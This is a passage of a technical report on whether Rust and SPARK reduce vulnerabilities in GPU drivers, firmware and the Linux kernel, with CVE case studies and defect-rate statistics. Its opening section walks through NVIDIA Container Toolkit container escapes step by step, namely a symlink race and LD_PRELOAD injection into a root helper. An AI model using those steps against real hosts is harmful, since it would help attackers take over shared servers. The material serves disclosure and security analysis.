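Many GPU servers run programs in containers, which package a program with the files it needs. A container shares the host's kernel but should not see the host's files or other containers. Before the program starts, NVIDIA's Container Toolkit adds the device files and driver libraries the container needs to use the GPU. This step requires root privileges on the host.

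The NVIDIA Container Toolkit is written largely in Go, which checks array bounds and frees memory automatically. The security company Wiz found two serious vulnerabilities in it that let attackers escape from a container, and neither involved a memory error.

The first, CVE-2024-0132, was a race over file names, which NVIDIA fixed in September 2024. The toolkit looked for certain CUDA libraries in the container image and made them available at a standard location inside the container. The attack went like this:

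1. The attacker prepares an image in which the expected path looks harmless when the toolkit checks it.
2. Before the toolkit uses the path, the attacker replaces part of it with a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location.
3. The toolkit follows the link and makes the host's entire file system visible inside the container.
4. The attacker can only read these files. But they include the socket through which programs give orders to the container system, and a read-only file system doesn't stop a program from connecting to a socket.
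5. The attacker uses the socket to start a new container with full privileges, and so controls the host.

The code that followed the link was in a helper library written in C, so this isn't purely a Go failure, but the same sequence of file operations would have been just as vulnerable in Go or Rust. Wiz found a way around the first fix, and NVIDIA had to issue another in February 2025 under a new number, CVE-2025-23359.

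The second flaw, CVE-2025-23266, could be exploited without a race condition. While setting up a container, the toolkit ran a small helper program on the host as root, and this program inherited environment variables from the container image. One such variable, `LD_PRELOAD`, makes Linux load a chosen library into a program before it starts. The helper's working directory was the container's filesystem, so an attacker could put a malicious library in the image, set `LD_PRELOAD` to point to it, and run code as root on the host. The attack required only a three-line image definition. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in July 2025.

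Every memory access in the second attack was legitimate. A proof could have ruled out the attack only if someone had first specified that a privileged program must not take its environment from an image, and anyone who thought of that rule could have fixed the bug without a proof.

NVIDIA's management software has similar problems. In September 2026, the company disclosed 14 flaws in its Infrastructure Controller, which automates the management of physical servers. Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026) reports that the worst was a hard-coded password or similar credential, with a severity of 9.8. Others let attackers insert commands into database queries or skip authentication, and these kinds of flaws can all occur in any language.

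Programs written in memory-safe languages can still crash. *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, 2026) describes a flaw that lets attackers crash DCGM Exporter without logging in. DCGM Exporter is written mainly in Go and reports the condition of GPUs to monitoring systems. Hundreds of servers were exposed to the flaw.

A customer who escapes from a container in one of these ways gains control of the host without attacking the GPU driver. For a cloud company that relies on containers to separate its customers, replacing OpenRM with Nova would close the route through the driver but not this one.

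### Caliptra, an open root of trust

AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Caliptra in 2022, an open design for a root of trust that a manufacturer can build into a larger chip, such as a processor or an accelerator. The project publishes both the hardware design and the firmware, which is written in Rust.

Caliptra starts before the rest of the chip. Its boot ROM checks the signature on Caliptra's own firmware and derives keys from a secret unique to the chip. Caliptra then records a hash (a short fingerprint) of each piece of firmware the chip loads and can sign these records for attestation. Version 2 adds a second controller that can manage the secure start-up of the whole chip.

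Rust alone would allow the boot ROM to panic, which could leave a chip unable to start. The developers therefore test that the finished ROM contains no code for handling a panic. The compiler can remove that code only if it has proved that nothing can reach it, so a ROM that passes the test cannot, for example, panic on an out-of-range index. This comes closer to SPARK's proof that a program has no runtime errors, but it is weaker because the test would not detect integer overflows, which wrap around silently instead of panicking in Rust's usual release settings.

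Outsiders can read Caliptra's source, unlike most of NVIDIA's SPARK firmware. It is less clear which accelerators ship with Caliptra, because chips take years to design and vendors often don't say whose root of trust they use. Caliptra would also cover only the first row of the table above. An accelerator with a flawless Caliptra block could correctly verify a GSP-like firmware image and still be exposed to any bugs in that image.

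### AMD, Intel and Windows

Kernel Recipes' *A Rusty Odyssey* lists four Rust drivers in Linux's graphics subsystem as of 2025: Asahi, Nova, Tyr and RVKMS, which drives a virtual display for testing. None of them supports an AMD or Intel GPU.

AMD's Linux driver, amdgpu, is written in C and has more than five million lines, most of them in header files generated from hardware descriptions. Intel's two main drivers, i915 and xe, are also in C. Both companies load closed firmware onto their GPUs, and neither has published enough to show what languages that firmware is written in. AMD and Intel have less reason to replace their drivers than the community had to replace Nouveau, since they have the documentation for their own hardware and their drivers already work.

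On Windows, all three companies supply closed kernel-mode drivers, presumably written in C and C++. Three of the seven flaws in the May table affect Windows, and no Linux project can help with those. Microsoft publishes tools for writing Windows drivers in Rust, but no GPU company appears to have used them for a display driver.

Microsoft has put Rust into a neighbouring part of the system, the kernel code that handles two-dimensional drawing. Check Point, a security company, found that a malformed image file could make this code use an index beyond the end of an array. Rust's check caught the error and the code panicked, which crashed Windows. In C, the same bug might have let an attacker corrupt the kernel's memory, so Rust limited the damage to a crash. Microsoft fixed the bug in 2025.

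### Google's and Amazon's AI chips

Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips run mostly in the companies' own data centres, so outsiders see little of their firmware. Google distributes the library that operates a TPU only in compiled form. Amazon publishes the C source code of its Linux kernel driver for Trainium but keeps the library above it closed-source.

In December 2025, Amazon announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small Rust component of its hypervisor, with a machine-checked proof that the engine keeps virtual machines apart. Nobody offers as strong a guarantee for a vGPU manager. But Amazon introduced the engine with Graviton5, a general-purpose processor, and the proof concerns that processor's memory, not what an accelerator's firmware might do with the data it receives.

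A customer renting these chips has to rely on the provider, as with NVIDIA's closed firmware. But NVIDIA sells its GPUs, so researchers such as Lin and colleagues can buy one and attack it.

### A possible rule for new Linux drivers

In December 2025, LWN reported that Dave Airlie, a senior DRM maintainer, had told the annual summit of Linux maintainers that DRM was only "about a year away" from refusing new drivers written in C and requiring Rust (quoted in patrick_g, 2025, *No resistance to change?*). Only the four quoted words are Airlie's own. Daniel Almeida, one of Tyr's developers, repeated the remark in an article quoted in OSnews' *The future for Tyr* and treated it as a reason to get Tyr into the kernel quickly.

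The year in the forecast is almost over, and the maintainers do not appear to have announced a decision on refusing C. They have a practical reason to wait, because mainline Linux still has no Rust driver that can run a program's work on a GPU. If they refused C before the Rust abstractions for job submission were ready, makers of new hardware would have no way to get a working driver into the kernel.

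The rule would also have a limited effect. It wouldn't affect amdgpu, i915, xe or Nouveau, and it wouldn't apply to OpenRM, which NVIDIA distributes outside the kernel. AMD and Intel usually add support for a new GPU to an existing driver. Intel did write a new driver for xe, which entered the kernel in 2024, and under such a rule the next new driver would be in Rust.

A Rust requirement for DRM drivers would affect new companies sooner. Linux keeps drivers for AI accelerators in a separate directory, but they use DRM's framework, so the maintainers could extend the requirement to them. A start-up that wanted its chip to work with an ordinary Linux kernel would then have to write its driver in Rust. The requirement would not apply to the Trainium driver, which Amazon distributes separately.

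Linux users who didn't need the hardware in question could still build a kernel without Rust. A reader replying to patrick_g thought the more important question was when Rust would enter a core part of the kernel, because not every user would need it before then.

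## Evidence on whether the languages reduce bugs

No published study appears to compare defect rates in GPU drivers or firmware before and after a change of language. NVIDIA could have made this comparison for the two programs in its 2018 SPARK trial, but it has released no bug counts. A comparison of Tyr and Panthor will be possible once Tyr can run work submitted by programs. *Rusty Linux* (Panter, 2024), a review of research on Rust in the kernel, called for better security metrics, which are still missing for GPU code. The available evidence comes from other drivers, other parts of the kernel and other industries.

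### Would Rust have prevented past driver bugs?

Li and colleagues collected 240 CVEs in Linux device drivers from 2020 to 2024. At least two people examined each one, and the team judged whether the bug would still exist if the driver had been written in Rust.

| Judgement | CVEs | Share | Largest groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust prevents it automatically | 82 | 34% | 41 race conditions, 15 use-after-frees, 15 unchecked return values |
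| Rust prevents it if the programmer also takes care | 113 | 47% | 44 buffer overflows, 24 reference-counting errors, 17 null pointers |
| Rust does not help | 45 | 19% | 24 logic errors, 7 missing permission checks |

This study can therefore be cited for the claim that Rust prevents 34 percent of driver vulnerabilities or for the claim that it prevents 81 percent. The difference depends mostly on how one counts panics. Li and colleagues put nearly all the buffer overflows in the middle row because a plain translation into Rust would turn the overflow into a panic, which still lets an attacker crash the machine. For someone mainly worried about attackers taking over the machine, turning overflows into panics provides most of the benefit, and moving the 44 overflows into the first row would raise the 34 percent to just over half. The reference-counting errors should stay where they are, since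 Rust prevents them only if whoever writes the abstraction gets the counting right.

Rust would not have prevented one overflow, CVE-2023-6238. A user could give a storage device a smaller buffer than the device expected, and the device then wrote past the end of the buffer into kernel memory. GPUs also write directly to the computer's memory, so a GPU driver could have the same kind of bug.

The researchers also found an arithmetic bug in the Rust driver for Apple GPUs. To work out the size of a buffer, the driver multiplied four numbers as 32-bit values and only then converted the result to 64 bits:

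```rust
let size = (4 * region * tiles * layers) as usize;            // before
let size = (4 * region * tiles) as usize * layers as usize;   // after
```

If the product exceeds 4,294,967,295, the first version overflows before the conversion. Under the kernel's default settings for Rust, the overflow causes a panic. In C, an unsigned product would have wrapped around to a small number, and the driver might have allocated a buffer that was far too short.

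The study's main weakness is that its rewrites are hypothetical. A real rewrite would also introduce new bugs, which the study cannot count. The sample covers all kinds of drivers. Most of it dates from before February 2024, when the kernel project began assigning its own CVEs, so it over-represents bugs that somebody thought worth reporting. The number of CVEs that were safety violations also differs between the paper's text and its table (113 or 120). The text seems to have repeated the totals for the three judgements by mistake, which would not affect the judgements themselves.

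*An Empirical Study of Rust-for-Linux*, which examined six Rust drivers, likewise concluded that Rust reduces kernel vulnerabilities but can't eliminate them.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernel releases, has given higher numbers. In May 2026 he said that a proposed Rust type could remove about 80 percent of kernel CVEs, according to It's FOSS's *Rust Could Eliminate 80% of Linux Kernel CVEs!* (2026). The type would mark data from programs or hardware as untrusted, and the compiler would presumably reject code that used the data before checking it. Slashdot's *Rust Will Save Linux From AI, Says Greg Kroah-Hartman* quotes him as saying that Rust gets rid of 60 percent of kernel bugs, apparently because the compiler catches mistakes such as forgotten locks and unchecked errors.

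He has reviewed kernel security bugs since 2005, so his estimates are better than most, but they are still estimates, and the new type isn't finished. The compiler could also force a programmer to check a value without being able to determine whether the check is correct. The C driver that Lin and colleagues attacked checked the slot count from the GPU, but against the wrong limit.

### CVEs in the kernel's Rust code

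The Linux kernel now contains enough Rust code that some of it has been assigned CVEs. All those identified here are in the Rust version of Binder, which passes messages between processes on Android. That version entered mainline Linux in 6.18.

Kroah-Hartman (gregkh, 2025) announced the first one, CVE-2025-68260, on 16 December 2025. Binder keeps a list of processes to notify when a given object goes away. The code that deletes the object took a lock, moved the list into a temporary variable, released the lock and then worked through the list. Meanwhile, another thread could take the same lock, which no longer protected the list, and remove an entry. Both threads would then be changing the same links, which could corrupt the list.

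The removal was in an unsafe block. OSV's *CVE-2025-68260* (2025) reproduces the safety comment, in which the programmer reasoned that an entry is never in the list of any object but its owner. The programmer had forgotten the temporary list. A year earlier, Li and colleagues had used the kernel's function for removing list entries to illustrate that Rust's types can't enforce some rules. The caller of that function has to know that the entry is in that list.

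Kroah-Hartman wrote that the bug only causes a crash, but OSV lists a severity of 7.8 out of 10, with high impact on confidentiality and integrity. Whoever scored it may have assumed that an attacker could exploit the corrupted list.

At least six more followed by July 2026:

- In February, Binder mishandled an empty array of file descriptors and tried to write eight bytes past the end of a buffer. A check caught the write and Binder returned an error. The cause was a special use of the number zero that the Rust authors had copied from the C version, as Red Hat's *CVE-2026-23194* explains.
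- In May, two flaws fitted together. Binder copied a table of offsets into the receiving process's memory and then read the values back, which is safe only if the receiver can't change them, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-43433* (2026). But Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-43434* (2026) describes how Binder could put pages into the wrong memory mapping, which let a process write to Binder pages that it should only have been able to read.
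- A third flaw in May was a plain logic error. Red Hat's *Bug 2468195 (CVE-2026-43435)* (2026) says that the code for detecting spam ran before Binder had counted the current request.
- In July, Binder could leave a listener behind after removing the object it belonged to, the subject of NIST's *CVE-2026-64466* (2026), and possibly leak memory.
- The other July flaw affected only 32-bit kernels. The clean-up code went through a table of eight-byte entries in steps of four bytes, and took the empty half of each entry for a reference to the first object. It therefore released that object too many times, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-64467*.

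That makes at least seven. Another, CVE-2025-38033, may or may not count as a Rust CVE, and Kroah-Hartman said he had no idea.

Seven is slightly more than the roughly five CVEs that Rust code would have had at the same rate per line as the rest of the kernel. *XRust* (Xu, Ze and colleagues, 2026) counted 50,703 lines of Rust in the kernel in September 2026, 19,726 of them in drivers. TechSpot (2026) puts the whole source tree at about 40 million lines, so Rust makes up roughly 0.13 percent. By TechSpot's figures, the four releases from 6.19 to 7.2 had about 4,000 CVEs, and 0.13 percent of that is about five.

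The raw counts don't suggest that Rust code in the kernel has fewer CVEs per line, but they are weak evidence either way. Much of the 40 million lines is old driver code that few people run or examine, whereas Binder is new, complicated and reachable from ordinary apps. New code usually has more bugs. The kernel's CVE team also assigns numbers very freely, including for memory leaks. However, the kernel had fewer than 50,703 lines of Rust for most of the period, so Rust's true rate per line was higher than the raw counts suggest. Kroah-Hartman guessed in *CVEs for experimental (rust) code ?* (gregkh, 2025) that there had been so few Rust CVEs until then because so little Rust code was in use.

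The types of bugs are more encouraging than their number. Only the first of the seven clearly corrupted memory by violating Rust's rules, while half of the C driver bugs that Li and colleagues classified were safety violations. Seven bugs is a small sample, though, and they all came from one driver.

AI has also increased the number of bugs people find. TechSpot reports that the number of CVEs per Linux release stayed near 500 for years, reached about 1,000 with 7.0 and passed 1,500 with 7.2, and that AI tools found most of the recent ones. If a company had replaced a C driver with a Rust driver at the start of 2026 and the number of CVEs had stayed the same, the Rust driver could well be an improvement, because people were finding three times as many bugs elsewhere in the kernel. Researchers can avoid this problem by using the same tools on both drivers in the same month.

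### Audits of the abstractions and drivers

CVEs show what people have happened to find and report. Two research teams have instead gone looking for bugs in the kernel's Rust code.

In *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings*, Momeu and Sen (2026) used AI agents to audit Rust layers over C code. An agent reads both layers, looks for a rule in the C code that the Rust layer fails to enforce, and writes a program to break that rule. In one library for remote logins, for example, a function returned text stored in a buffer that the C code would free on the next call. Rust's compiler allowed a second call while the program was still using the first text, so a program with no unsafe code could read freed memory.

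In the kernel's abstractions, the agents found 11 bugs that cause undefined behaviour and four unsafe functions whose documentation omitted a condition callers must meet. The kernel's memory-error detector confirmed eight of the 15. Momeu and Sen did not show that an ordinary program could trigger any of them. An unsound abstraction may do no harm until someone writes a driver that misuses it.

The list is probably incomplete. In repeated audits of another library, 15 of the 51 previously unknown defects turned up in only one audit. False alarms seem rare, since a second AI model checked the 838 findings from those audits and rejected only one.

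Xu and colleagues looked for races that Rust permits, in which each step holds the proper lock but the steps interleave badly. Their tool, XRust, takes two operations that use the same data and runs them one after the other in both orders, then at the same time. If the simultaneous run ends in a state that neither order produces, there may be a bug.

They found a race of this kind in rnull, a driver for a simulated disk. Nobody should be able to change the disk's block size while it is on, so the driver checks first:

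```rust
if self.config.lock().powered {
    return Err(EBUSY);
}
// another thread can switch the disk on here
self.config.lock().block_size = new_size;
```

The driver takes the lock for each line but releases it in between. In that gap, another thread can switch the disk on with a block size of 512. The first thread then sets the stored size to 4,096, which no longer matches the size the disk is using. Rust allows this because no two threads access the data at once. Holding the lock throughout prevents the bug.

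The tool also found a new race in Binder but none in Nova or Tyr. That is weak evidence in favour of the GPU drivers, because they accounted for only 30 of the 1,735 pairs the researchers identified. The tests also ran outside the kernel without a GPU, so they could not reveal a race with the hardware.

### The crash in Windows graphics code

In a fault that Check Point found in Windows, a failed bounds check crashed the whole machine. Check Point Research's *Denial of Fuzzing* (2025) describes how the company started with 16 image files made up of drawing commands and fed altered copies to Windows. The test machine crashed every few days. To find out which file caused the crash, the researchers had the machine send each file to a second computer before opening it. The crash came after about 380,000 alterations.

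The file that triggered the failure described a curve that should have had four points but had 17. The bounds check failed when Windows converted the widened curve into a region of the screen.

Microsoft replied that the code had behaved as expected, rated the problem moderate and did not treat it as urgent. Check Point objected that a failed check shouldn't bring down the system. An attacker with an ordinary company account could use the file to crash every Windows desktop the account can log in to. I think Check Point is right that this is a vulnerability, but Microsoft is also right that the check worked as intended. On a GPU server with many customers, a crash like this would interrupt every customer's work but would not expose their data.

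The same fuzzing campaign found flaws elsewhere in Windows graphics code, presumably in C or C++, that might disclose memory or let an attacker run code. It is rare for one campaign to find bugs in both old and new code, and here the Rust bug had the milder effect. However, this is only one Rust bug, which Check Point said was probably the first publicly disclosed in a Rust part of the Windows kernel.

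### Google's figures for Android

The most impressive numbers come from Google. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports one memory-safety vulnerability in roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++. The Rust vulnerability was a buffer overflow in an image library, and Google fixed the bug before release.

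A rate based on one event is very imprecise, but chance can't explain a gap this large. For one event in 5 million lines, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is about 1.1 per million lines, still about 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++.

A bigger concern is that the two figures may not measure the same thing. Researchers and attackers have had many years to find flaws in Android's C and C++, and much less time to find them in its Rust. Vander Stoep does not explain how he calculated the figure of 1,000. Google has also promoted Rust heavily, so it has a stake in the result. Still, these problems would have to be enormous to account for a factor of 1,000, and I'd be surprised if they accounted for most of it.

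It is harder to say whether the figures carry over to drivers, which depend more on unsafe code. About 4 percent of Android's Rust is in unsafe blocks. Li and colleagues counted the unsafe lines in three Linux drivers and in the abstractions that each one came with:

| Driver | Unsafe share of the driver | Unsafe share including abstractions |
|---|---|---|
| Apple GPU | 0.8% | 4.2% |
| Binder | 3.4% | 7.7% |
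| NVMe storage | 1.5% | 7.7% |

By this measure, the drivers have at most about twice as much unsafe code as Android. If vulnerabilities rose in proportion, the drivers would have about 0.4 per million lines, which would still be a very low rate.

A line of unsafe code in a driver is probably riskier than one in Android's Rust code as a whole. Android's 5 million lines of Rust include about 200,000 unsafe ones. At the rate for C code, those would have produced around 200 vulnerabilities, but Google knows of only one. Vander Stoep suggests that this is partly because programmers can wrap unsafe code in small pieces and check each piece separately. This is harder in the kernel, where the rules for using an interface safely may be undocumented, as with the DRM scheduler, and a device can change memory in ways the compiler doesn't account for, as with Nova's command queue.

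*Asterinas* (2025) argues that safe layers over an old kernel inevitably need a lot of unsafe code, though it is also promoting a rival design, an operating system written in Rust from scratch. It also identifies a soundness problem that Linux tolerates. Kernel code must not sleep while it holds certain locks, and Rust's ordinary rules don't prevent this. With one of these locks, the kernel may treat code that sleeps as finished with some data and free that data too early.

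The kernel audit suggests how large the difference could be. The kernel has about 31,000 lines of Rust outside its drivers. If Momeu and Sen's agents examined all of them, 11 bugs would be about 360 per million lines, or 1,800 times Google's rate. The comparison isn't fair, because Google counted vulnerabilities and the agents counted anything unsound, including faults that no current driver triggers. Still, it makes me doubt that Google's rate applies to kernel abstractions.

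### What a clean record would prove for Nova

Nova has no known CVEs, but a short calculation shows that this is only weak evidence that the driver is safe.

In December 2025, nova-core had 6,872 lines of code. Suppose that vulnerabilities occur at a constant rate of *r* per thousand lines, independently of each other, and that people have found every one. The expected number is then 6.872 × *r*, and the probability of finding none is

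e^(−6.872 × *r*)

This probability falls to 5% when 6.872 × *r* is about 3, which makes *r* about 0.44. Zero vulnerabilities would therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.44 per thousand lines, or 440 per million, which is a little under half of Google's figure for C and C++. Showing that Nova's rate was as low as the one Google reports for Android's Rust would require 15 million lines without a vulnerability.

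The calculation is also far too generous, because people have certainly not found everything. If they find only a fraction *p* of the vulnerabilities, the limit becomes 0.44 ÷ *p*:

| Share of vulnerabilities found | Rates that a clean record excludes | Chance of a clean record at Google's C and C++ rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Above 0.44 per thousand lines | 0.1% |
| 50% | Above 0.87 | 3% |
| 10% | Above 4.4 | 50% |
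| 1% | Above 44 | 93% |

Nova's true share is probably near the bottom of the table, because the driver has hardly any users and attackers have no reason to study it. Even if Nova were as bad as old C code, it would have about an even chance of a clean record if the share were 10 percent, and would almost certainly have one if the share were 1 percent.

The other assumptions are also doubtful. Bugs cluster because a developer who misunderstands a rule will often break it in several places, as happened in Nova's command queue. The result also depends on what people count. None of the 14 faults that Nova's developers fixed has a CVE, but three involved undefined behaviour.

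### Defect rates for SPARK and other verified software

SPARK has been in industrial use for much longer than Rust, and some older projects published defect rates. Praxis, the British company that developed SPARK, reported about 0.22 defects per thousand lines for SHOLIS, a 27,000-line system that advises on landing helicopters on ships. For Tokeneer, an access-control system of about 10,000 lines that Praxis built for the US National Security Agency, it reported no defects after delivery.

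These rates are low, but Praxis counted the defects itself. It also wrote formal specifications and employed highly skilled people, so it's impossible to tell how much of the result came from the language. Tokeneer was a demonstration project that never had many users, so its count of zero defects has the same weakness as Nova's. Even if the code had no defects, a sample of 10,000 lines would rule out only rates above 0.3 per thousand lines.

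In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three systems that run across several computers and whose developers had proved them correct with tools other than SPARK. They found 16 bugs that the proofs had missed, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results. None was in the verified protocols. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly where verified code met unverified code, and from mistakes in the specifications and tools.

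This suggests that reviewers of NVIDIA's firmware should look hardest at the places where C calls SPARK and at the models of hardware registers. It's also decent evidence that proofs prevent the bugs they are meant to rule out, since the researchers looked for bugs everywhere and found none in the proved parts.

### The cost of two languages

Defect rates don't measure the work of maintaining two languages in one kernel. In early 2025, Christoph Hellwig, a maintainer of the kernel's DMA code, rejected a Rust abstraction for that code that drivers such as Nova need. He argued that mixing languages would make Linux much harder to maintain. If a developer changes a C function, somebody also has to update the Rust layer on top.

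If the function's arguments change, the Rust layer no longer compiles, so the compiler exposes the problem. But if the function keeps the same arguments and starts to free one of them, the Rust layer still compiles even though it is now unsound. Only someone who knows both the function and the Rust layer is likely to notice.

Linus Torvalds replied that the abstraction did not change Hellwig's code. Maintainers who dislike Rust may ignore it, he said, but they can't stop others from using their C interfaces. The Rust developers have to repair their own layer when it breaks, which is a lot of work for a small group.

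The kernel has had two versions of Binder and now has two drivers for the same Mali GPUs. This duplicates some work, and developers may have to fix the same logic error twice.

Supporters reply that Rust saves time in review. At Google, Rust changes need about 20 percent fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spend about 25 percent less time in review. Developers also roll back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Vander Stoep compared changes by Google's Android developers, many of whom write both languages, so the differences are less likely to come from Rust programmers being more skilled. They could still come partly from teams choosing Rust for tasks that suit it.

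Kroah-Hartman makes a similar argument for the kernel, saying that if the compiler checks that a driver handles errors and takes the right locks, he doesn't have to. He adds that Rust has already pushed developers to clean up C interfaces, and that this cleanup would be worth having even if Rust disappeared.

I find this convincing for drivers and much less so for abstractions. Google's reviewers are paid, trained and mostly working on one side of the language boundary. In the kernel, each new abstraction needs someone who understands both Rust and the C code beneath it, and few people do. Asahi's and Tyr's developers both waited a long time for abstractions. Later drivers will benefit from that effort, so each should take less work.

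Reviewers are getting busier. TechSpot reports that the kernel's security list went from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day over two years, and that Torvalds called the list "almost entirely unmanageable". AI can do some of the checking of unsafe code. Momeu and Sen's AI audits of Rust libraries outside the kernel typically cost less than $50 each. Repairs are slower, and of the 78 findings they had reported to maintainers, 24 had been fixed.
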